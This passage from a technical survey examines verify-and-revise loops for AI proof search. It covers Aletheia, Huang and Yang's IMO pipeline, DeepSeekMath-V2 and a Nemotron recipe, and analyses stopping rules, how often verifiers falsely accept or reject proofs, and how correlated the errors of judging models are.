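Aletheia's verifier gives one of three verdicts. In Google DeepMind's published flowchart, a correct solution becomes the final output, one that needs minor fixes goes to the reviser (the corrector), and one with a fatal flaw goes back to the generator. In the coat problem, path B would go to the corrector because only its last step is wrong. Path A would go back to the generator because adding and subtracting the percentages is the wrong method from the start.

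Invented rates can illustrate the possible gain from this routing. Suppose 30% of rejected paths have a small fault and 70% have a fatal one. The corrector repairs 50% of the small faults and 4% of the fatal ones, and a fresh attempt succeeds 10% of the time.

| Policy | Chance that the next path is correct |
|---|---|
| Always start again | 10% |
| Always revise | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 17.8% |
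| Revise small faults, restart after fatal ones | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22% |
| The same, but the verifier calls a third of small faults fatal | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18% |

In the last row, routing has lost almost all of its gain over constant revision, so it is worthwhile only if the verifier can judge how serious a fault is. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, doubt that it can. A model may detect a gap in a proof without being able to solve the problem, and then it cannot determine whether the gap is easy to close.

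### Huang and Yang: one proof, revised until it passes five checks

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop from publicly available models with no extra training. One model plays every role, using different prompts:

1. The solver writes a proof. Its prompt tells it to report partial results if it can't find a complete solution.
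2. The solver reviews its proof and improves it.
3. The verifier checks the proof step by step and writes a report of the issues.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes issues that are not real.
5. The solver revises the proof using the report, and the program goes back to step 3.
6. The program accepts or rejects the proof.

Step 2 makes a second call to give Gemini 2.5 Pro another 32,768 tokens for reasoning. That was the most it could use in one call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft.

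The verifier's prompt separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error, such as a false calculation or an invalid inference, breaks the argument. The verifier skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as the other cases. A justification gap is a step that may well be true but lacks a sufficient argument. The verifier assumes the step holds and checks everything after it. The corrector therefore gets a list of issues from the whole proof, not only the first issue.

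The program accepts a proof if it passes five separate checks, and rejects it if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing. Huang and Yang set no fixed number of rounds. Dang and colleagues put the number at around 20 per run, with up to 100 runs for a hard problem. Five checks protect well against errors that the verifier usually detects. If each check is independent and catches an error 60% of the time, all five miss it with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, but if each catches it only 10% of the time, all five miss it 59% of the time.

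The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, all since overtaken. Early runs with Gemini included hints for two problems, to use induction on one and coordinates on the other, but later runs solved both without hints, using more computation. No model solved the sixth problem. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had earlier let each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best. The chosen solutions scored 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5.

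That comparison overstates what revision contributes, because many runs of 20 rounds can use far more computation than 32 attempts. The evidence for the five solutions is the proofs themselves, which Huang and Yang published in full. In a later test on other problems, the pipeline's own verifier passed many wrong proofs. MathArena provided stronger, independent support for the design by running the published code on a 2025 competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

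### DeepSeekMath-V2: a pool of proofs

Shao and colleagues keep many proofs in play at once. Their final model fills all three roles in this search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each.
2. The program selects the 64 proofs in the pool with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each of them with eight of its analyses, chosen at random but with preference for those that report an issue.
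4. For each pair, the model writes one revised proof, which goes into the pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to 16 iterations, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

Pairing one proof with eight analyses lets the search try several repairs of the same proof in parallel. If one analysis reports an error that isn't there, it spoils only one of the eight revisions.

The 64-check rule is far stricter than Huang and Yang's. An error that one check catches 10% of the time survives 64 independent checks only 0.1% of the time. But the rule also rejects more sound proofs. If the verifier wrongly objects to a sound proof 1% of the time, the proof has a 53% chance of passing all 64 checks. If it wrongly objects 5% of the time, the chance is below 4%. The rule is practical only with a verifier that rarely invents errors, and DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to produce one.

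The search fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs.

Dang and colleagues estimate that the search can take up to 64,000 model calls and eight billion tokens per problem, or about $3,000 at January 2026 prices. Their count matches 64 new proofs per iteration, each checked 64 times, for 16 iterations. Pairing 64 proofs with eight analyses each would give 512 new proofs per iteration, and checking each one 64 times would cost about eight times as much. The search stops much sooner on easy problems.

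### The Nemotron recipe

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., September 2026) presents a search modelled on DeepSeek's, along with its code, its training data and an account of what did not work. The search uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model from Nvidia: the public release, one trained further on written proofs, critiques and revisions, and one given further RL on writing proofs.

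In the first round, each of the three versions writes 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, 384 in all. The prompts suggest different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or searching for counterexamples. The two specially trained versions then each judge every proof eight times, and the program accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it full marks. If no proof passes, the program takes up to 16 of the best from the pool, attaches up to eight critiques to each, and asks all three versions for four revisions of each. The search lasts at most eight rounds. The program then uses a separate prompt to score every finalist 48 times on the Olympiad's 0-to-7 scale and submits the one with the highest average.

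The system officially entered the 2026 Olympiad and scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Three of the four complete proofs came from the first round, so revision contributed to only one. The search found every submitted proof in its first 100 minutes, and continuing to the 4.5-hour deadline improved none of them. The search on problem 6 continued after the deadline. In round 8, more than eight hours into the search, the system found a proof that independent mathematicians unofficially gave four of seven points.

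#### What revision added

Revision mattered more on a development set of 30 problems. The table shows how many of them had an accepted proof after each round. The single model is the RL-trained version, which did best alone. The rows use different amounts of computation, so they show the effect of further rounds, not the benefit of using three models.

| System | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
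|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 23 |
| Three models | 13 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 25 |

The problem set probably overstates the value of later rounds. Moshkov and colleagues chose the problems based on the results of a preliminary run, and included ten because that run first solved them between rounds 3 and 8.

They also tried more elaborate ways to revise, and none raised the final result:

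- Giving the corrector a summary of lessons from all the attempts at a problem sped up the early rounds, but after ten rounds it had solved 42 of 51 problems, compared with 44 for ordinary revision.
- Revising first the proofs with the fewest zero scores, instead of those with the best average, also ended at 44.
- Asking the corrector to combine the useful parts of four different proofs solved 22 of 47 problems after one round. Ordinary revision also solved 22, and 21 were the same problems.

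Moshkov and colleagues tested a filter that judged each first-round proof three times instead of 64 and passed only the best 32 to the corrector. They took problems that the normal system had solved by revision and traced each accepted proof back to the first-round attempt it had grown from. The filter would have discarded that attempt in 44% of the problems. Experts graded 14 of the proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct. (The problem behind the other one had a faulty statement.) Although the experiment didn't test routing with three verdicts, the same risk applies there, because a quick early judgment can discard a flawed proof that revision would have saved.

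#### How many attempts, and how strict a verifier?

In the first round, adding attempts from a different version of the model helped more than adding attempts from the same one. Doubling the RL-trained version's attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 13 to 14. Adding 64 attempts by the other specially trained version instead, for about the same number of tokens, raised it to 15. The best proofs for all 30 problems gained 24 points this way, compared with four from doubling.

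Moshkov and colleagues also tested different acceptance rules on 300 difficult proofs. They counted a proof as correct if it got full marks from a jury of three models from other companies: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Judgments that must give full marks | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8, from one specially trained version | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| 16 of 16, from both (the rule used) | 1.1% | 81.3% |
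| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The version in the first row was trained on written proofs and critiques. A verifier that rejects four correct proofs in five can still suit this kind of search, because a false rejection does much less harm than a false acceptance. A false acceptance ends the search for new proofs, while a false rejection only prolongs it. The rejected proof stays in the pool, where it usually ranks high enough for revision and can still be the final submission. A loop that overwrites each rejected path can lose correct proofs this way, so it needs a less strict verifier.

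The false acceptance rates may be underestimates, because the jury can make the same mistakes as the verifier. At the Olympiad, both gave the submitted proofs about 32 points, two more than the official graders did, and the whole difference came from the two problems the system failed.

### What each call sees

All three pipelines have the verifier judge a proof in a separate call. *QED* (2026), an open-source system for research problems, lists sharing a context between prover and verifier as one cause of failure, because it led to circular reasoning. With separate contexts, its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs.

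The corrector's context is harder to choose, because the corrector needs the useful steps of a failed proof but not its wrong idea. Dang and colleagues describe a "cognitive plateau", in which the verifier keeps finding flaws that the corrector fails to remove, and the score hardly changes. The score can be misleading at this point, because a proof based on a promising new idea may expose new gaps and score lower than the one it replaced.

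Their solution is to take the doubtful claim out of the proof. The program starts with four proofs and accepts one if it gets full marks from three separate checks. Otherwise it proceeds as follows:

1. A model reads the best failed proofs and writes down the unproved claims they depend on, each as a self-contained statement.
2. Fresh calls that have never seen the proofs try to prove each statement, while others try to prove its opposite.
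3. The program stores whatever they manage to prove.
4. In the next round, all but one of the solvers receive the stored results. The remaining solver sees only the problem.

In the coat problem, path A depends on the claim that a rise of 25% followed by a cut of 20% always gives a net rise of 5%. A fresh call could disprove this with a price of 100, which rises to 125 and then falls back to 100. The counterexample gives the next solver a reason to abandon the method, whereas a note on path A might only lead it to adjust the figures.

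With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pipeline scored 87.6% on the 30 hardest problems of IMO-ProofBench, a set of Olympiad-style proofs, at about $9 per problem. DeepSeek's search had scored 61.9% on the same problems, but much of the gap may come from the newer model. Holding the model fixed gives a better test. The pipeline raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 23.8% with a single call to 85.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 15.2% to 66.7%. These scores were assigned by a program that has a model compare each proof with a reference solution. In a comparison using Gemini 2.5 Pro, human experts gave the pipeline more than twice the score of Huang and Yang's, at less than a tenth of the cost.

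The Nemotron experiments seem to conflict with this, since sharing lessons between attempts brought no lasting gain, but the two systems share different things. Nemotron's summary passed on a model's opinions about earlier attempts, while Dang and colleagues pass on statements that a separate call has proved and another has checked.

### Revising against resampling

Every revision uses computation that could have gone to a fresh attempt. In 2024, Snell and colleagues argued that using extra computation well while solving a problem could help more than using a larger model, and that the best mix of revising and sampling depended on the problem's difficulty. The models they tested are now obsolete, and how best to use the extra computation remains an open question for each new generation of models.

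Wu and Raghunathan compared revision with best-of-N on their mathematics problems. They matched compute by setting N = r + 1 for r rounds of revision, so both methods generated the same number of paths. Best-of-N returned a path that the verifier accepted, or a random one if it accepted none. Revision did better than best-of-N for the original Qwen3-8B and for the generator trained with the verifier in the loop. It did worse for the generator trained with RL on first attempts alone, which had never learned to use feedback. The self-trained verifier improved both methods for every generator.

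This exception matters because RL on single attempts is the usual way to train a reasoning model. Work on such models often favours resampling. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts beat attempts written one after another, for Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models in mathematics and programming. The study tested three explanations for why sequential attempts do worse: they lack a final vote, their context is longer, and they search more narrowly. The narrower search had the largest effect, and measurements inside the models showed later attempts copying patterns from earlier ones.

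Whether resampling or revising works better also depends on the number of attempts. *ReAPO* (2026) compared k independent attempts with k/2 pairs, in which the model could try again after a verdict on its first attempt. With a very small Qwen model on the 2025 AIME, independent attempts did slightly better when there were only a few. The pairs did better with larger budgets, and matched the coverage of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer attempts. This is probably because independent attempts keep repeating the same common mistakes, which a retry might avoid.

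Together, the results favour revision when the feedback is informative and the generator has learned to use it. Otherwise, fresh attempts are safer. A search that keeps a pool of candidates can combine revision with fresh attempts.

More rounds can eventually reduce the number of problems a system solves. Wu and Raghunathan ran many loops per problem with their best generator and verifier and counted the problems that at least one of k loops solved. This coverage generally rose for the first ten rounds. When k was large, coverage eventually peaked and then fell, and the peak tended to come later for harder problems. The fall means some loops had a correct path and lost it, which can happen when the verifier rejects a correct path and the corrector then introduces an error. A program can avoid this loss by keeping earlier versions, as the pool searches do.

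### Deciding when to stop

A fixed limit on rounds is the simplest stopping rule, but a limit that suits one task can be too long or too short for another. With *RubricRefine* (2026), a method for checking programs that call software tools, about 90% or more of the tasks stopped by the second round for every model tested. Wu and Raghunathan's mathematics loops were still improving after 20 rounds.

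The program can instead revise a solution until its text stops changing, then use the remaining computation for a new, independent attempt. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) does this without a verifier. An unchanged solution may still be wrong, so the rule only indicates when to restart.

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works out whether one more revision is likely to help a particular path. Let b be the probability that the path is correct given the verdicts so far, f the chance that the corrector fixes a wrong path, and d the chance that it damages a correct one. By the earlier break-even formula, applied to a single path, another revision helps on average only if b is below f / (f + d).

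The rule can prevent the stronger generator's loss in the earlier single-round example. There the corrector fixed 20% of the wrong answers it received and broke 50% of the correct ones, so the threshold is 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%. The verifier rejected 10% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. The table shows b after one and two independent rejections.

| Generator | b before any check | After one rejection | After two |
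|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 18%: revise | 3%: revise |
| Stronger | 80% | 36%: keep | 8%: revise |

After a single rejection, revising the stronger generator's answer is still more likely to make it worse than better, so the program should check the answer again before changing it.

On a version of GSM8K designed to stress the loop, the rule's final accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher than that of five compulsory rounds of revision, and it used an average of 0.72 rounds. Most of that difference came from the damage the compulsory rounds did. In some of Wu and colleagues' runs, the corrector turned about 94% of the correct answers it received into wrong ones. The verifier's acceptance rate can keep rising while accuracy falls, so a developer who watches only that rate would miss the decline.

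To estimate f and d, the method needs up to 300 pairs of answers from before and after revision, labelled right or wrong. It also assumes that errors in repeated checks of the same answer are independent. The estimates become unreliable when the verifier's checks barely separate right answers from wrong ones. In that case, Wu and colleagues recommend a simpler rule that replaces the current answer only if the new one does clearly better in the checks. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) also derives rules that stop when a score crosses a threshold. These rules were more cost-efficient than earlier rules of thumb on a programming benchmark with three leading models.

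When the rounds run out, the program must either return its best rejected path or abstain. Nemotron's search returns the best rejected path. On the development set, its accepted proofs earned 167 points on 25 problems, and its best rejected proofs added 21 points on the other five, averaging about four out of seven. Returning a rejected proof makes sense in a competition that gives partial credit. In research, someone would have to find the error in each of those proofs, so Aletheia's ability to report failure is useful. But abstention is only as reliable as the verifier, because the system will still return a wrong proof if the verifier accepts it.

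### A guarantee for the accepted answers

Every extra path gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong one. Suppose every path is wrong and the verifier accepts a wrong path 1% of the time. A loop that checks one new path per round has an 18% chance of accepting one within 20 rounds. A search that checks 512 new paths in one round almost certainly accepts at least one.

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, October 2026) gives a procedure that keeps this risk below a limit the user chooses. If the program stops at its first accepted path, the procedure guarantees that at most, say, 10% of runs return a wrong one. If the program collects several paths, the limit applies to the average share of them that are wrong. The guarantee holds however the generator adapts to the verifier's feedback.

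The procedure learns from records of past runs in which someone has labelled every path as correct or wrong. In each round of a new run, it compares the verifier's latest scores with the scores that wrong paths received in the same round of past runs. Let w stand for the new scores, and let L(w) estimate how many times likelier such scores are for a correct path than for a wrong one. With m wrong paths on record for that round, the evidence for the new path is

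E = (m + 1) × L(w) / (L(w) + the sum of L over the m wrong paths).

If the new path is also wrong, its scores should look like those of the other m, so E is at most 1 on average. It follows that E reaches 200 for a wrong path at most once in 200 times. The program can then divide the error limit equally among the rounds and accept a path when

E ≥ number of rounds / error limit.

With 20 rounds and a 10% limit on the total risk of a false acceptance, the threshold is 200, which keeps the risk from each round to at most 0.5%.

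This basic version is very cautious. E can't exceed m + 1, so reaching 200 takes about 200 recorded wrong paths for that round alone. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to find how far they can lower the threshold while keeping the guarantee. In a simulation in which the verifier's scores became more misleading as the run went on, the adjusted procedure with a limit of 10% made errors in 8.2% of cases. That took 600 labelled runs of 50 rounds each. They also tested it on protein design, with 300 labelled runs of 30 rounds for each of two generators, but not on language-model reasoning.

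The guarantee limits errors across all runs, including those in which the program accepts nothing, so the error rate among returned paths can be higher than the limit. If the program returns a path in only 20% of runs, up to half of those paths could be wrong without breaking a 10% limit. A user who cares about precision also needs to know how often the program returns a path.

The main assumption is that the new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A different model, a new prompt or harder problems would violate it. For mathematics problems with known answers, a program could label thousands of past paths with little effort. For proofs, experts would have to grade the path from every round of hundreds of runs, and for open research problems it is hard to say which past runs are comparable.

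## Wrong answers that the verifier accepts

If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the loop ends with that answer. More computation can make this more likely, because extra attempts give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. A corrector that works from the verifier's objections also tends to leave in the errors that the verifier misses.

### Longer searches, less reliable answers

This example uses 100 problems, half easy and half hard. A single path is correct with probability p = 0.5 on the easy problems and p = 0.01 on the hard ones. The verifier accepts 90% of correct paths and 10% of wrong ones. The generator samples paths independently until the verifier accepts one or the attempt limit is reached. The counts in the table are rounded, but precision is calculated from the unrounded counts.

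| Tries allowed | Problems answered | Right answers | Wrong answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 23 | 7 | 75% |
| 5 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 65% |
| 20 | 95 | 49 | 46 | 51% |

The verifier is equally accurate on every try. By the precision formula, an accepted path is correct 90% of the time on an easy problem and 8% of the time on a hard one, regardless of the number of earlier tries. But on a hard problem, one try seldom produces an accepted path, while twenty tries produce one 90% of the time. Going from five tries to twenty adds about 25 answers, of which about 21 are wrong.

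Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a single problem. If the verifier accepts a share s of all paths, the chance that the loop returns a correct answer within N tries is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the chance of success approaches the verifier's precision on that problem but never exceeds it. On the hard problems in the example, this limit is 8%.

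### The 2024 argument and later replies

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this ceiling widely known. They used the short programming tasks in HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to judge whether programs were really correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. For many of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were really correct was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of retries could have closed the gap.

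Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even with free computation. With a weak model and a large penalty, it could be zero, meaning that the model was better left unused. In the 100-problem example, if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the value of a right one, the best limit is three attempts.

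The models in that study are obsolete, but its argument is arithmetic and applies to any verifier with a fixed rate of false acceptance. Iyengar's work, from October 2026, confirms the ceiling. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result because the two shares have different denominators. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs. If the tests pass every correct program, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

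For verifiers that return a score, Iyengar traces a similar effect to the threshold. For 16 of 19 such verifiers, wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. The difference disappeared when he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A developer who changes the generator therefore has to measure the verifier again.

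The ceiling also depends on how the system picks its answer. If it returns the highest-scoring path, the ceiling depends on the precision at the top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average precision of all accepted paths. On MATH-500, selecting by a combined score from many verifiers gave a correct path for 86 to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, selecting by the same score gave a correct path for only about 43%, less than using a single verdict.

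Iyengar concludes that no fixed rule for dividing computation between attempts and checks works everywhere. In his method, developers label a small pilot sample, typically 32 paths per problem, and use it to choose the models, the number of attempts and the number of checks. On new problems, at least one version of the method always came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, whereas every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. For example, when an agent had only one attempt at each software bug, adding a verifier lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct repairs and the agent could not try again.

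That last figure counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. Under this measure, extra tries can stop helping but never do harm. Stroebl and colleagues penalize wrong answers more than missing ones, so their curve eventually turns down. Such a penalty suits research, where wrong proofs take time to refute.

### Revision keeps the errors that the verifier misses

Unlike an independent attempt, a revision is written to address the verifier's earlier objections. Suppose the verifier in the coat problem checks arithmetic but not which price a percentage applies to. A path takes 20% of the original 80 euros, miscalculates it as 18, and gets 100 − 18 = 82. The verifier rejects the path and reports that 20% of 80 is 16. The corrector fixes this and gets 84, which the verifier accepts. The revision has removed the only error that the verifier could detect, but the answer is still wrong because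 the 20% should be taken from 100 euros.

A hypothetical example shows how this can make revision worse than starting again. Suppose a fresh attempt at a hard problem produces a correct proof 2% of the time and a wrong proof that the verifier accepts 4% of the time. One in three accepted proofs is then correct. Suppose revising a rejected proof also produces a correct one 2% of the time, but produces a wrong one that the verifier accepts 18% of the time. Only one in ten accepted revisions is then correct.

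Real correctors can do much better than this. In Wu and Raghunathan's comparison at equal computation, revision beat best-of-N for two of the three generators. The outcome depends on how often the corrector removes an error and how often it only rewords the proof so that the verifier no longer detects the error. A developer can't work this out from the verifier's error rates on first drafts, and so has to measure those rates on revised paths too, as Hegazy and colleagues do with their records of past runs.

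### Top marks on 28 of 30 problems

The clearest case is Huang and Yang's pipeline, which revises one proof until it passes five checks in a row. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 30 hardest problems of IMO-ProofBench and had experts grade the proofs. They allowed up to 100 runs per problem, each with up to 30 rounds. Dang and colleagues report that the pipeline gave its own top mark to a proof on 28 of the 30 problems, and that most of those proofs were completely wrong.

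The experts awarded the pipeline 24.8% of the available points, or about 52 out of 210. A complete proof earns seven points, so at most seven of the 28 accepted proofs can have earned full marks. A single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.6%. On the 18 problems written for the benchmark, the pipeline scored 17.5% and the single call 15.9%, so the extra computation gained very little. The same pipeline had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, so a result on six problems can be a poor predictor of performance on another thirty.

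The long search may also be a cause, since the pipeline made a hundred runs per problem with a fixed verifier, and the marks don't separate this effect from that of revision. When Dang and colleagues ran the pipeline on a smaller budget, it accepted proofs for only 15 of the 30 problems. A grading program with access to reference solutions gave full marks to 14 of these and zero to the other. Fewer attempts probably explain part of the improvement, but the program is also more lenient than the experts. On 1,000 proofs that people had already marked, it gave at least six points to 31.7% of those that people had given five or fewer.

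The one proof that the verifier wrongly accepted in that rerun opened with a statement that it was incomplete, followed by two claimed partial results and the step that remained unproved. The pipeline's prompt instructs the solver to report partial results when it has no full solution, and the verifier apparently checked only whether those results were true. Dang and colleagues ran the same text through the verifier 20 more times, and it passed six times. After they deleted the statement that the proof was incomplete, it never passed. At a pass rate of 30%, a proof has only about a 0.2% chance of passing five checks in a row, but if a search tries many such proofs, the chance that at least one passes is no longer small.

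Dang and colleagues call convergence on a wrong proof a "cognitive well". The verifier gives the proof a high score, so the loop either stops and returns it or spends the remaining rounds polishing it. In one of their examples, the verifier gave six points out of seven to a completely wrong solution, and later rounds never produced anything better. On a cognitive plateau, by contrast, the verifier keeps finding flaws that the corrector can't remove, so the low scores at least show that the proof is flawed.

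### Testing the doubtful claim by itself

The fresh-context method described earlier is meant to address both patterns. It selects the most important doubtful claims from a failed proof, normally three, and uses fresh calls to try to prove each claim and its opposite. The program stores a claim as proved only if the claim's proof passes the verifier and the proof of its opposite fails. It stores the opposite under the reverse condition. If both proofs pass or both fail, the claim remains unresolved.

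A program can catch some false acceptances by also trying to prove each claim's negation, since a claim and its negation can't both be true. It stores a claim only if the verifier accepts a proof of it and a fresh call fails to find an acceptable proof of the negation. Suppose the verifier accepts a bad proof of a false claim 10% of the time, and a fresh call finds an acceptable proof of the negation 60% of the time. If these events are independent, the program stores the false claim 4% of the time (10% × 40%).

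After some algebra, one Olympiad problem reduced to the claim that for every number α between 0 and 1, some odd number n does not divide the sum of the whole-number parts of α, 2α, …, nα. Extracting this claim let the pipeline concentrate on the step missing from its earlier proofs, and it went on to solve the problem.

The best evidence that the extraction step helps comes from an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 30 IMO-ProofBench problems. Dang and colleagues removed the step and let the ordinary loop of solving and checking use up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many as the full pipeline needed for its hardest one. The reduced version scored 34.3% and the full version 55%. But more rounds of extraction did not consistently raise the score. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, one round gave 52.4%, three gave 58.1% and six gave 47.6%, though these differences may be mostly noise on a 30-problem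 test.

The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. Dang and colleagues think that a flawed proof in the context distorts judgment of the claims taken from it. They tested 73 extracted claims with Gemini 3 Flash, first alone and then with the original problem and two earlier attempts in the context. The model settled 30 claims alone and 25 with the context. It settled 20 claims only without the context and, judging from the totals, 15 only with it, a split that could easily arise by chance. The researchers also ran no test with irrelevant text of the same length, so even a real effect might come from the longer input.

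The pipeline also depends on a strict verifier. On the 1,000 marked proofs, this verifier wrongly gave high marks to 17.2% of the poor ones and low marks to 26.1% of the good ones. A variant that could also read three of the pipeline's own attempts agreed with the human marks much more often, but it gave high marks to 26.9% of the poor proofs and seemed to make the pipeline worse. In a loop, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, so the most accurate grader is not necessarily the best one. The feedback is also deliberately limited to a short list of mistakes, some phrased as questions, so that the corrector has less to tailor the next proof to.

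### Scores that rise while accuracy stays flat

Wu and Raghunathan measured the same effect using Qwen3-8B as both generator and untrained verifier. On their mathematics problems, the verifier's scores rose from round to round, while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

Part of such a rise can be automatic. In a loop that stops at acceptance, accepted paths stay accepted and each round adds more, some of them wrong. The verifier may also be making more mistakes on revised paths than on first drafts. A formula from Wu and colleagues helps to tell these apart. If the verifier checks all the current paths afresh, the share it accepts should be

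b + (a − b) × Q,

where Q is the share of paths that are correct, a the true acceptance rate and b the false acceptance rate. With a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and Q = 0.2, the verifier accepts 26% of paths. If it accepts 50% several rounds later, while Q and a are unchanged, b must have risen to 0.4. The formula needs an estimate of Q, so someone still has to label a sample of the revised paths.

With the self-trained verifier, the precision of accepted solutions rose over later rounds as the loop accepted more of them, a gain that did not occur with the untrained verifier. The ceiling on repeated search does not rule this out, because it is based on the assumption that each new path has the same chance of being correct, and good feedback raises that chance.

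Evaluations of the loop can miss the same errors. Shao and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad improved with more rounds of revision, but they measured this by a majority vote of 32 analyses from their own final verifier. Scores would rise whether the proofs got better or only became more likely to pass this verifier. Their expert-marked competition results support the system as a whole but don't show how much each round contributed.

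### How far repeated checks help

If a verifier usually catches an error, several independent checks will rarely all miss it. But if 5% of wrong proofs contain an error that the verifier never detects, no number of checks can bring the false acceptance rate below 5%.

Stricter checking also rejects more correct proofs. The next table uses assumed rates. The generator writes a correct proof 2% of the time, and each check passes correct proofs 99% of the time and the other 95% of wrong proofs 10% of the time.

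| Passes required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 99% | 12% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 98% | 25% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 95% | 28% |
| 64 | 5.0% | 53% | 18% |

The first few checks remove almost all the wrong proofs that repetition can remove. After that, further checks reject only correct proofs, so precision falls, and requiring 64 passes gives a less reliable result than requiring two. The long series of checks in DeepSeek's search makes sense only if many wrong proofs contain errors that a single check occasionally finds.

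Taking a majority vote of the checks has a different weakness, because it amplifies whatever most checks already conclude. If each check accepts a certain wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine accepts it 73% of the time. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the precision ceiling exactly when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

One test used verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen model, lowered the accuracy ceiling for 61% of the problems and barely changed the share answered correctly. On GPQA, the same change raised the ceiling for 86% of the questions and, with 64 candidate answers per question, increased accuracy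 by 4.8 percentage points. The benefit of repeated checks therefore depends on the task, and a small labelled sample can show whether there is one.

A verifier can also make the same error on different attempts at a problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between the errors that an answer checker made on eight attempts at the same problem. At that correlation, eight attempts provide about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was strongest for answers such as fractions, roots and intervals, and close to zero where the answer needed only a change of format. If the checker can't read the correct answer to a problem, sampling more correct attempts won't help.

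### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model might catch errors that the first one always misses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their verdicts are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten verdict sources, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and so were worth about 3.5.

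More accurate judges shared more errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right on more than 90% of the comparisons. Their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

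A more varied panel of judges isn't always more accurate. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, from 1.9 judges' worth to 3.8. On one test, however, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second test, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%. All these judges were asked to choose the better of two responses, and errors in checking proofs may follow a different pattern.

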